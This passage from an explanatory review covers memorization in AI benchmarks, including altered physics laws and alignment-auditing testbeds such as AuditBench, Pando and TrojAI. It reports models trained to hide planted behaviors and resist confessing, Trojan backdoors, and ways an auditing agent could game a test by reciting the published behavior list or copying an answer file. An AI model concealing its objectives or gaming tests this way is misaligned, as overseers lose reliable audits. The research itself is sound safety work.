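The version with changing names tests whether an agent can revise what it has learned. Between tasks, seven tool names change places in a cycle. With only three tools, for example, name A might switch from reading files to listing folders, B from testing connections to reading files, and C from listing folders to testing connections. An agent that wants to read a file calls A and gets a list of folders. C used to list folders, so the agent tries C, which tests a connection. B used to test connections, so the agent tries B and can read the file. With seven names, this method takes six extra calls if the tool has moved. The average is 4.25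 extra calls per task because the names an agent needs don't always change.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 used 5.6 and 7.5 times as many extra actions, though they used some of these to explore tools they hadn't tried before. Gemini made the right next call in 11.0% of cases, about the same as the 10.8% expected from random choice. Claude still completed every episode in this version, so a perfect score can come from a long search rather than from working out the pattern.

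A simulated computer is easier to vary than real software, but Dong and colleagues recommend similar variation in tests on real websites and desktop programs. A generator would change file names, layouts and data, and a seed would control disturbances such as network delays so that testers could replay an episode exactly. They also recommend updating tasks, environments and graders as a single version, and replaying a sample of the tasks before release. They haven't tested how much such variation would lower the scores of agents that had memorized the original tasks. Some changes could also make tasks harder, for example if a new layout hides a button that was easy to find.

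### Altered physical laws

If an agent experiments in a simulated world with ordinary gravity and then reports Newton's law, its answer doesn't show whether it used the data. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes operations or numbers in the formulas of 12 textbook laws, including those for gravitation, refraction and radioactive decay, to make 108 altered laws. An easy law has one or two changes, a medium law adds one or two more, and a hard law adds another one or two.

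Newton's law gives the force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, give an example of how NewtonBench alters it:

*F* = *G′m*₁*m*₂/*r*^1.5

The constant *G′* has different units from *G*, so the result is still a force. Suppose an agent measures a force of 8 units at a distance of 1. At a distance of 4, Newton's law predicts 8/16, or 0.5, but the simulator returns 1. The force has fallen by a factor of 8 while the distance has grown by a factor of 4, so the exponent is log 8/log 4 = 1.5. The agent can then double each mass in turn to confirm that the force doubles. An agent that assumed Newton's law could have fitted a constant to the first measurement, but its prediction for the second would have been half the measured value.

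Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the agent measures the quantity directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent might see only how an object moves. It must then infer the force using other equations, which the prompt provides. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models found the correct formula without a tool for running code.

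| Model | Law alone: easy, hard | Complex system: easy, hard | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.4, 83.3 | 68.8, 29.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6, 66.7 | 61.8, 13.9 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6, 29.2 | 38.9, 3.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.1, 0.0 | 7.6, 0.7 | 5.3 |

These models are now old, but the high scores in the first column show that even they could find laws that contradict the textbook. The lower scores on hard laws are difficult to interpret, because those laws are both more complex and less familiar, as Zheng and colleagues point out. The table also has no scores for the unaltered laws, so it doesn't give a variant gap.

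Difficulty with calculation explains many of the failures. When GPT-4.1 could run code, its score on the easy laws rose from 20.1% to 59.7%. But the overall score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 47.5% to 43.3% with code. Zheng and colleagues think that stronger models stop exploring too soon when they can run code, and settle for a formula that fits fairly well.

Zheng and colleagues say that models can't solve these problems by recall. That claim was reasonable for models trained before October 2025, when the group published the altered laws, but later models may have seen them. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) still tests models on the same 324 combinations of laws and settings.

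### Rearranged and extended equations

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, made one set of variants that leaves the physics unchanged. They started with a standard collection of 100 physics equations, turned one of the inputs into the output, and solved for it. Rearranging Newton's law in this way, for example, gives the distance:

*r* = √(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*F*)

The agent gets data and a description of the variables, and has to find the formula. It could instead recall the textbook version and rearrange it, so Zheng and colleagues consider such variants vulnerable to memorization.

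Shojaee and colleagues kept the complexity of the new formulas, measured by the number of variables, constants and operations, within the range of the originals, which should limit the shift in difficulty. They also removed problems that a language model could solve without the data. This filtering makes recall less useful, but it may also leave the problems that models find hardest, so a lower score on the remaining 111 doesn't measure the effect of rearrangement alone. Even after the filtering, GPT-4o-mini found the right formula for 7.2% of them without seeing any data.

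A second set of 128 problems combines familiar terms with invented ones. In chemistry, for example, −*kA* is a familiar term for the reaction rate of a substance with concentration *A*, and *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴) is an invented one. A numerical solver checked that each equation had a solution, GPT-4o judged whether it was new, and two experts judged whether it was plausible. The best systems, which used models that are now old, solved 31.5% of the rearranged problems and 28.1% of these extended ones.

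Llama 3.1 8B's error on the original equations fell sharply within the first few attempts. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization, since a search through the data should improve more gradually. The rearranged formulas were of similar complexity but didn't show the same pattern, which suggests that the sudden fall wasn't due to the original formulas being simple.

The same formula can take many forms, so Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 problems.

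### Discovery and interference from prior knowledge

Changing a law makes the textbook answer wrong, but it can also make the task harder for a solver that has learned the textbook law. A model that has learned that gravity follows an inverse-square law may stop before it has enough data to detect that the exponent is now 1.5. A solver with no prior physics wouldn't have this disadvantage, so its failure would be better evidence that it can't discover laws from data.

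Scientists have to notice when data contradict their expectations and revise them, which is a good reason to include some altered laws. But prior knowledge usually helps in real research, so a test in which it is always partly wrong may underestimate how well a model would do there.

Testers can separate the two effects by presenting the same altered law with neutral names, such as *a*, *b* and *c* instead of masses and distance. If a model then finds the law more often, the familiar names were interfering, and if it finds it less often, its knowledge was helping despite the altered exponent. *PhysGym* is a set of simulated physics experiments designed for this kind of comparison, and it lets researchers control how much prior knowledge the agent receives. Testers can also count how often a model submits the unaltered textbook formula, which gives an old-answer rate for laws.

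The best evidence on current models comes from SciLaws-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026 with 118 problems based on published research. In one of its two parts, the researchers add new structure to a published formula, fit the modified formula to real data, and let the agent query a simulator that follows it. They tested 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Huang and colleagues first tested whether models could recall each formula when given only the names of its inputs and outputs. They counted a formula as recalled if the model reproduced it in at least three of five attempts. All 14 models recalled the formulas for 11 problems, and no model recalled those for another 46.

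On the 11 familiar problems, models recovered at least the published part of the law in 92% of cases, compared with 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. They found the complete altered law in only 12% to 13% of cases in both groups. GPT-6 found it in 42% of cases overall and 39% on the unfamiliar problems, so its success evidently doesn't depend on remembering the published formula.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that recall helps with the familiar part of a law but not with the new part. They show no overall sign of interference, which should have made complete recovery rarer on the familiar problems. But the two groups contain different formulas, and if the well-known ones are simpler, their simplicity could hide the effect of interference. On one problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the published form but none found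 the complete law. The models may have stopped looking once the familiar formula fitted, or the added term may have been hard to detect in the simulator's noisy data.

Other results suggest that the inference itself is a major obstacle. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) had 11 leading models investigate simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. The strongest agents passed only half of the worlds, and consistently failed those that required them to infer hidden structure. Every world departs from textbook physics, so interference from memorized physics alone doesn't readily explain why the failures were concentrated in the worlds with hidden structure.

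Tests of this kind also need worlds in which nothing has changed, because an agent may learn to expect an altered law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one such control among its 15 basic scenes, a room with three balls that obey ordinary physics. The other 14 scenes each change one law, so an agent that claimed every scene had an altered law would be wrong about only one.

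## Randomizing the planted property in alignment testbeds

Planting a new behavior in a model organism makes a published answer useless, much as altering a physical law makes the textbook formula wrong. This protects a testbed better when its makers have more properties to choose from. AuditBench has a fixed list of 14 behaviors, while Pando, another testbed, draws its rules at random from a much larger set.

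A testbed with only one answer is the most vulnerable to memorization. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it blind. Three teams found the objective, but as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, people can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. An AI agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, so it can repeat the game as long as the answer isn't in its training data.

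### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues made AuditBench's 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

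The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. Some models were therefore trained on examples of the behavior and others only on descriptions of it.

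Many of the models then revealed their behavior when questioned. In the original release, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confessions on about 51% of test prompts for models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on transcripts. They used two kinds of further training to make the models more secretive. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and reduced confessions more. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

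The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the model has a planted behavior, but not which one. It can chat with the model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten predictions, and another language model decides whether any of them correctly describes the planted behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. The table shows some of the success rates.

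| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| The model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| The model completes many answers whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

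In the three most successful configurations, an auxiliary model wrote a large batch of varied prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. For example, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, even though both groups have the same 14 behaviors. The best tool reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on the two groups trained on transcripts.

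### Reciting the list

An agent that knows the 14 behaviors could submit ten of them without querying the model. Each behavior belongs to four of the 56 models, so the ten predictions would include the right one for 40 models, or about 71%. That is well above the best tool's 58.0%.

This is a calculation, and nobody has reported an agent using the list this way. The published results are unlikely to include such lookup, because Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 before they published the list and instructed it to use only the auditing tools and its own working folder. The risk is greater for later agents, which may have memorized the list.

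If an agent has the list and can rule out any four behaviors, its ten predictions are certain to include the right one. A short conversation may be enough to rule out constant flattery or frequent self-promotion, for example.

Allowing fewer predictions would make recitation succeed less often, 21% of the time with three predictions and 7% with one. But the list would still turn an open question into a multiple-choice one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, one model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries describe this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The list would have given them the right description.

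Adding behaviors to the list makes recitation less useful, but the new behaviors may not be as easy or as hard to find as the old ones. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the model that defers to users even when they're wrong in only 17 of 64. Replacing the first behavior with the second could therefore lower the success rate from 94% to 27% even if the agent recited no memorized answers. This difference also depends on the tool. With Petri's summaries, the agent found animal welfare in 37 runs and deference in 41, so deference was easier to find.

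Researchers can also fit their tools to a short list of behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, which cover six behaviors, and included those 12 in their final results. The tools may work less well on other behaviors.

### Random rules in Pando

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) plant rules that a program can draw at random, as it draws numbers for a template. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car and says whether to buy it. Five of the description's ten fields have two possible values, such as new or used, and the other five are whole numbers, such as the price. The other scenarios are about choosing a film and deciding whether a request to an AI system violates a policy.

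The planted rule is a decision tree, which checks one field at a time until it reaches a yes or no. A tree of depth 1 checks only one field, so the rule might be to buy the car if it is used. With a tree of depth 2, the rule might be to buy a used car only if it has all-wheel drive, and a new car only if it doesn't.

To make a tree of depth *d*, the program chooses *d* of the ten fields. Every path through the tree tests all of them, possibly in different orders. The program splits numeric fields near their median and assigns the answers so that 40% to 60% of cases are yes. An investigator therefore cannot do well by always giving the same answer.

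If every number field has a single threshold and every path covers an equal share of cases, there are 20 possible rules at depth 1, from ten fields and two ways to assign yes and no. A tree of depth *d* has 2ᵈ endpoints, so a tree of depth 2 has four. Two of them must be yes to keep the balance, and there are six ways to choose those two. With 45 possible pairs of fields, this makes 45 × 6 = 270 rules. The same calculation gives 8,400 rules at depth 3 and about 2.7 million at depth 4.

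These figures include some rules that use fewer fields than the tree has. At depth 2, four of the six ways to assign the answers make one field irrelevant. For example, if both endpoints for used cars are yes and both for new cars are no, the drivetrain doesn't matter. But thresholds can differ between branches, which adds many rules to the total. The estimate therefore gives only the rough size of the answer space.

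Zhong and colleagues planted each rule by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 100,000 descriptions with the tree's answers. They worded the descriptions in about 1,000 ways so that the model would learn the rule instead of a sentence pattern. They kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on separate test cases.

They also controlled whether and how the models explain their decisions. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some learned only to answer yes or no. Without this control, an internal tool might appear successful on a model that would have revealed its rule if simply asked. There are 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and explanation training, or 720 in all.

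### Learning a rule from ten examples

The test uses 100 inputs for each model. The investigator sees the model's answers to ten of them, chosen at random, and has to predict its answers to the other 90. GPT-5.1 writes a rule that fits the examples, and GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to the remaining inputs. Every method works with the same ten examples and may also use the output of one tool.

The most successful internal tool was RelP (relevance patching), which works backwards from the model's answer through the network and scores each word's contribution to that answer. Zhong and colleagues add up these scores for each field to show the investigator which fields seem to matter.

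They also tested two simple methods that don't use a language model. Nearest neighbor finds the example most similar to the new input and repeats its answer. Tree voting generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the examples, and takes a majority vote of the rest. The table shows the estimated number of rules and the percent accuracy for models without explanation training.

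| Depth | Possible rules | Examples only | Examples and RelP | Tree voting | Nearest neighbor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 72.8 |
| 2 | 270 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 67.4 |
| 3 | 8,400 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 million | 57.2 | 60.8 | 58.2 | 59.0 |

The size of the answer space helps explain the fall in accuracy. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 patterns, so they can tell apart at most 1,024 rules. That can be enough at depths 1 and 2, but not at depths 3 and 4. No investigator could reliably identify a rule of depth 4 from ten examples alone, so low accuracy at that depth is weak evidence of the investigator's skill.

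Nearest neighbor is a useful baseline because it doesn't infer a rule. At depth 4 it scored 59.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.1 given only the examples, and RelP's 1.8-point lead over nearest neighbor is within the margin of error. So an accuracy of 60% at this depth is weak evidence that an investigator found any part of the rule, although it is clearly better than guessing.

RelP did find part of the rule. Zhong and colleagues also compared the fields in GPT-5.1's proposed rule with the fields that mattered, using the F1 score, which is high only if the proposal includes most of the right fields and few wrong ones. At depth 4, the score was 56.7% with RelP and 34.0% without it. The investigator often identified the right fields but not how they combined.

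When the model had learned to explain the true rule, asking it to explain itself helped the investigator most, giving 81.8% accuracy, compared with 79.4% with RelP and 73.0% with only the examples. When the model had learned a false explanation, that explanation lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%, while RelP raised it to 78.7%. Several other tools for examining the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, which break its internal activity down into features with short descriptions, gave no reliable benefit.

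### Tools that always give the same answer

Because the planted rules vary, Pando can reveal when a tool responds to the subject instead of the rule. In one test with sparse autoencoders, the descriptions mentioned the car's condition about 123 times on average when the condition was part of the rule, and 110 times when it wasn't. They never mentioned the color in either case. If the only planted rule had been to buy used cars, the tool would have appeared to detect it very well.

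Zhong and colleagues measured this effect across the five two-valued fields in the car scenario. Whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% for the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The field's identity explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores.

Fresh rules also protect researchers from overfitting when they tune their methods. In a post about *Pando*, one of its creators describes adjusting prompts until they worked on a few test cases, then finding that the result wasn't statistically significant. The group also had an AI agent try to improve the investigation method, and it went through 78 versions in about 25 hours. The final version beat RelP by 2.0 points in the car scenario, where the agent had developed it, and by 1.4 points in the other two. These gains are within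 the margin of error, but their similarity suggests that the agent hadn't simply fitted its method to the car models.

Changing the scenario had little effect on difficulty. With the examples only, accuracy was 74.4% for cars, 73.6% for films and 76.8% for policy violations. The field names therefore seem to matter little for this investigator, whereas the depth of the tree clearly affects difficulty. People who make new instances can change the subject freely, but they should compare results only between trees of the same depth.

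### Published rules and fresh ones

A huge answer space protects a testbed only while the chosen answers are secret. According to the documentation by Zhong and colleagues, the folder for each published model includes a file with its planted rule. An agent that can open this file can copy the rule instead of investigating, as the agent in the Ansible case copied the official repair.

An agent that had memorized only the published rules could also do well, even without knowing which model it was investigating, because publication narrows the choice from millions of rules to the 240 in each scenario. If a wrong rule agrees with the model on half of all inputs, it fits all ten examples about once in 1,024 cases. On average, only about 0.2 of the other 239 rules would fit, so the agent could usually identify the right one. It could then predict nearly all the model's answers, even at depth 4,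 where the best tool reached 60.8%. This estimate of the agent's performance is again a calculation.

Testers can avoid the problem by training new models and keeping the rules private. Pando's code includes a program that draws a new tree at random and trains a model on it. This is much easier than adding a behavior to AuditBench, because the program computes the right answer for every training example. For a new AuditBench behavior, language models have to write thousands of conversations or tens of thousands of documents, and someone has to check that the result shows the intended behavior. The new Pando models still have to be as easy to investigate as the old ones, and drawing trees at random doesn't guarantee that.

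### Withheld models in TrojAI

Even a testbed with only two possible answers can be hard to cheat on if it has many secret instances. The task in TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, was to determine whether a model contained a Trojan, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the work of several research teams from 2020 onward.

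The evaluators tested the teams' detectors on withheld data and published the results on a leaderboard. The rounds covered image recognition, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, and later large language models. The evaluators also varied how they planted the Trojans, for instance by changing a network's weights or architecture.

A detector that guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time, but it is unlikely to do much better than that over many models. If half of 100 withheld models contain a Trojan, a detector that guesses has only about a 0.2% chance of getting 65 or more right. Knowing the two possible answers doesn't help the detector classify a model it has never seen, whereas an agent in AuditBench can submit most of the possible answers for every model.

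The program produced two kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and with reference models for comparison. It was much less accurate on large, complex networks, where a Trojan's effect on the weights became too small to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the misbehavior. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

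A method that worked for images often failed for text, and the teams had to do considerable work to adapt it. Such failures are not evidence of memorization, because the new rounds changed the task as well as the triggers. To measure how much a detector depends on familiar triggers, testers would have to change the triggers but keep the model's type and size the same.

### Triggers and behaviors that nobody planted

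Randomly choosing which property to plant doesn't ensure that the model has no others. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts from ordinary training data. For example, an image classifier may associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows show them in fields. An attacker could exploit this shortcut just as they would a planted trigger.

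Suppose the makers of a testbed train a classifier to answer "cow" whenever a small yellow square appears, and a detector reports that a patch of grass has the same effect. If the patch does have that effect, the detector has found a real flaw, but its report would be scored as wrong because the answer key lists only the yellow square. A supposedly clean model may have the same flaw, and reporting it there would count as a false alarm. Changing the square to a blue circle doesn't solve this, because the grass shortcut comes from the ordinary training pictures and can appear in every new instance.

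AuditBench had a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the agent's investigations and found that some models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the investigations, almost always with models trained with KTO. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. An agent that reported this behavior would have been right about the model but would have earned no credit.

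The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of test responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. But they note that the models may still have unwanted behaviors from Llama, which makes it harder to decide when an investigator has succeeded.

Testers can deal with this by trying a reported trigger or behavior on the model and, if it works, on the same model from before the planting. A trigger that works on both versions is real but wasn't planted, and one that works only on the later version came from the training, whether or not the makers intended it. Testers can then give separate scores for finding the planted property and for finding real flaws.

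Pando largely avoids the problem by asking the investigator to predict the model's output, and it scores predictions against that output even where it departs from the planted tree. An investigator that discovers such a departure can therefore benefit from it. This works well for yes-or-no decisions but would be difficult to apply to a behavior like subtle self-promotion, where many responses could count as a correct prediction.

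### What stays the same in every instance

A random draw hides which property the makers chose, but not the family they chose it from. In Pando, tree voting gives some idea of how much knowing the family helps, because it assumes that every rule is a decision tree. With the same examples, it was 2 to 4 points more accurate on average than GPT-5.1, depending on the explanation training. The advantage could be larger with a more thorough search, since tree voting tried only 50,000 trees at each depth. GPT-5.1's instructions also included some information about the family, because they asked for a concise rule that states which fields matter and their thresholds.

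The agent in AuditBench is also told to keep looking because a planted behavior definitely exists, an advantage that a company auditing a new model doesn't have. Including some models without a planted behavior would show how often an investigator reports one that isn't there.

The way a property is planted can also reveal it. In AuditBench, ordinary chat rarely revealed one model's bias toward Anthropic's researchers. But when a tool had the model write messages as the user, some of these invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and found the bias. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and then with SFT, and in 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts.

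The imaginary users resemble those in the training data, so the tool may work just as well on a new behavior that researchers plant in the same way. Changing the behavior therefore can't show whether an agent depends on such traces. This matters because Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their narrowly trained models are easier to audit than models whose unwanted behavior emerges more diffusely.

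To test for this dependence, researchers have to vary the method of planting, and preferably hold some methods out while developing their tools. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, tools that read or change internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, the same tools lowered it by an average of 3.8 points. Researchers who tested only on the easier first group would have recommended tools that slightly lower the success rate on the harder second group. The strength of the behavior doesn't fully explain such differences, since the results of internal tools still varied substantially after Szablewski and colleagues controlled for it.

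## Whether retrained model organisms pose the same task

If an agent identifies the planted behavior in a published model organism but fails on a second model with the same behavior, it may have memorized the answer for the published model. Alternatively, the second model may be harder to investigate, in which case an agent that had memorized nothing would fail on it too. Experiments from 2026 show that two such models can differ greatly in difficulty, even when they exhibit the behavior equally often.

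### Matching expression rates

A model's expression rate is how often it shows its planted behavior on prompts meant to elicit it. If an investigator asks ten questions about food, a model that recommends Italian dishes in 30% of its answers has a 97% chance of doing so at least once. At a rate of 10%, the chance is only 65%. Two copies of an organism therefore need similar expression rates. Otherwise, one may be harder to investigate just because it shows the behavior less often.

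Szablewski and colleagues matched these rates in a set of 61 organisms with three harmless behaviors. The set includes the submarine models, models with a preference for Italian food, and models with eight false beliefs about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers started from the small language models OLMo 2 1B, whose original training data is public, and Gemma 3 1B.

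The researchers used seven training methods. Six came from applying each of three techniques to a finished chat model in two ways, once with only the data about the behavior and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. Two of the techniques were transcript distillation and synthetic document fine-tuning, as in AuditBench. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

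For the seventh, integrated DPO, they repeated a stage of OLMo's original training, which uses about 378,000 pairs of responses, and arranged for a few of the pairs, at most 2.5%, to favor the planted behavior. The method is meant to resemble how a real model might pick up an unwanted behavior during ordinary training.

To match the expression rates, the researchers adjusted the number of training examples and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. They then measured the rates on 435 new prompts. Nearly all versions of a behavior had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate.

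A difference of six points is a close match for the submarine models, which mention submarines in about three quarters of their answers on military subjects, but a looser one for Italian food. Training raised the share of OLMo's answers that favored Italian food from 3.0% to between 9.2% and 14.5%, depending on the method, a gain of 6.2 to 11.5 points. Part of the difference between methods may be chance.

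The researchers also checked that the behaviors rarely appeared where they shouldn't. On 1,000 prompts about other subjects, no organism in the main comparison showed its behavior more than 1.0% of the time. A language model that read ordinary answers to 20 unrelated prompts could rarely guess the behavior. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents were exceptions, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

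### Equal expression, unequal difficulty

The main tests used four methods that examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text. Each method runs the same text through the organism and the model it was trained from, then uses the difference between their activations.

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language.
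- Activation steering adds a multiple of the average difference to the organism's activations while it writes, which exaggerates what the training changed.
- The logit lens converts the difference at one layer of the network directly into the words that it makes more likely.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, but first corrects for the changes that later layers would make.

For oracles and steering, an investigating language model that doesn't know the behavior has to name it from the output. For the two lenses, a judge that knows the behavior picks out the relevant words. The lens scores therefore measure how much information the output contains, even though an investigator might overlook it.

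The table shows the five OLMo submarine models from the main comparison. The last column gives the average probability that the logit lens assigned to relevant words at the final layer.

| Training method | Training examples | Expression rate | Logit lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated DPO | 385,283 | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 640 | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 368 | 74.9% | 20.8% |
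| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 3,040 | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 1,040 | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The five models have the same behavior and express it at similar rates, but the highest logit lens score is 20 times the lowest. Stronger expression can't explain the differences in score, because the integrated model mentions submarines most often and has the lowest score.

The ranking of the training methods varied between behaviors and between tools, so Szablewski and colleagues couldn't give a general rule for how hard each method makes an organism to interpret. Their most consistent result was that organisms trained with integrated DPO were usually among the two hardest to interpret with oracles and steering.

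Difficulty also depends on the investigator's access. The activation oracle's accuracy on the Italian food models varied widely between training methods when it could compare each organism with the original model, but was about the same for all methods when it had only the organism's own activations. Two copies can therefore be equally hard for one investigator and very unequal for another, so testers have to check the difficulty with the tools their agent will use.

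### Distilled copies

The researchers trained another 96 models by knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Most of the teachers were organisms from the first set. The researchers always paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and Gemma teachers with OLMo students, because a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up traits that aren't visible in the text. They again tried to match each student's expression rate to its teacher's.

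Investigators with activation oracles identified the behavior in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained organisms and 16.3% of tests on their students. The average was lower on students for every behavior and both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 points. Accuracy on students was 28.9% when their teachers were trained on transcripts, 21.7% when they were trained on documents, and 5.6% when they were trained with DPO.

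Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training data makes model organisms detectable. Instead of this data, a student learns from answers that the teacher wrote in its ordinary style, with the behavior mixed in.

These results show that a tester could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If the tester used the directly trained organisms as the originals and the distilled students as variants, the gap would be nearly 25 points, even though the behaviors and expression rates would be about the same in both sets and the investigators would not have looked up anything.

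### New order, new data and new base models

The smallest change to a training run is to reorder the training examples. The researchers did this twice for each of the seven OLMo cake models. The interpretability scores hardly changed in most cases, and where they did change, they varied much less than they did between training methods.

This is encouraging, but the cake models were hard to interpret in any order. If a tool almost never finds a behavior, its score has little room to fall, so reordering might matter more for a behavior that tools find often. The researchers say they lacked the resources to test this on the other behaviors. Reordering also sometimes changed the expression rate. One cake model showed its false beliefs in 29.7% of answers with the first order and 23.0% with another.

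Generating new training data had a larger effect. For the original submarine models, the researchers had a language model rewrite the responses in existing conversation datasets to mention submarines. For the new versions, the language model wrote everything, including the users' questions. The new versions had similar expression rates but were generally harder to interpret with the logit lens and steering, and the size of the difference varied a lot between training methods.

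The researchers changed how they produced the data in this experiment. Makers of a testbed would normally want to produce a second dataset by the same process, which might change the difficulty less. The study doesn't show how much the difficulty would change in that case.

For Italian food, the training methods ranked in much the same order under oracles and steering whether the base model was OLMo or Gemma, but for the cake models the rankings differed substantially. A training method that produces easy organisms from one base model may therefore produce hard ones from another.

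### Side effects of training

Training can also affect abilities that have nothing to do with the planted behavior. For example, two of the cake models might state false baking facts equally often, while one answers ordinary questions normally and the other keeps repeating itself. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose five measures for such differences:

- The behavior rate is how often the model shows the behavior when the trigger is present, which they compare with the rate when it is absent.
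- General knowledge is the model's accuracy on MMLU.
- Chat quality is its score on MT-Bench, where another language model grades its answers.
- Naturalness of reasoning depends on whether a language model can distinguish the organism's written solutions to school mathematics problems from the original model's.
- Naturalness of activations depends on how many of the words decoded from activation differences relate to the planted behavior.

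They applied these measures to Pando, whose models make yes-or-no decisions according to a planted rule. Zhong and colleagues had trained the models by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train a new model on each of 80 of the car-buying rules, 20 at each depth. They kept the base model, number of examples and required accuracy the same. The table compares the original and retrained models for rules of depth 4.

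| Measure | Base model | Original organisms | Retrained organisms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.6% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Chat quality (out of 10) | 7.5 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| How often a judge recognizes the organism's reasoning | 50% (chance) | 76.0% | 57.6% |
| Decoded words related to the behavior | 0% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The retrained models follow their rules about as accurately as the originals but are closer to the base model in chat quality and style of reasoning. Wang and colleagues then had investigators work out the rules of both sets of models with nine tools or baselines. For each pair of models with the same rule, they compared the change in the four side-effect measures with the change in the investigator's accuracy.

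The relationship was strongest for the logit lens, where changes in the four measures explained 25% of the variation in how much the tool's accuracy changed, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. Models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most also tended to become easier to investigate with this tool. The relationship was statistically significant for one other tool, which traces how information flows through the network, but that result depended on individual models. For an investigator that saw only ten of the model's answers, the four measures explained 1% of the variation.

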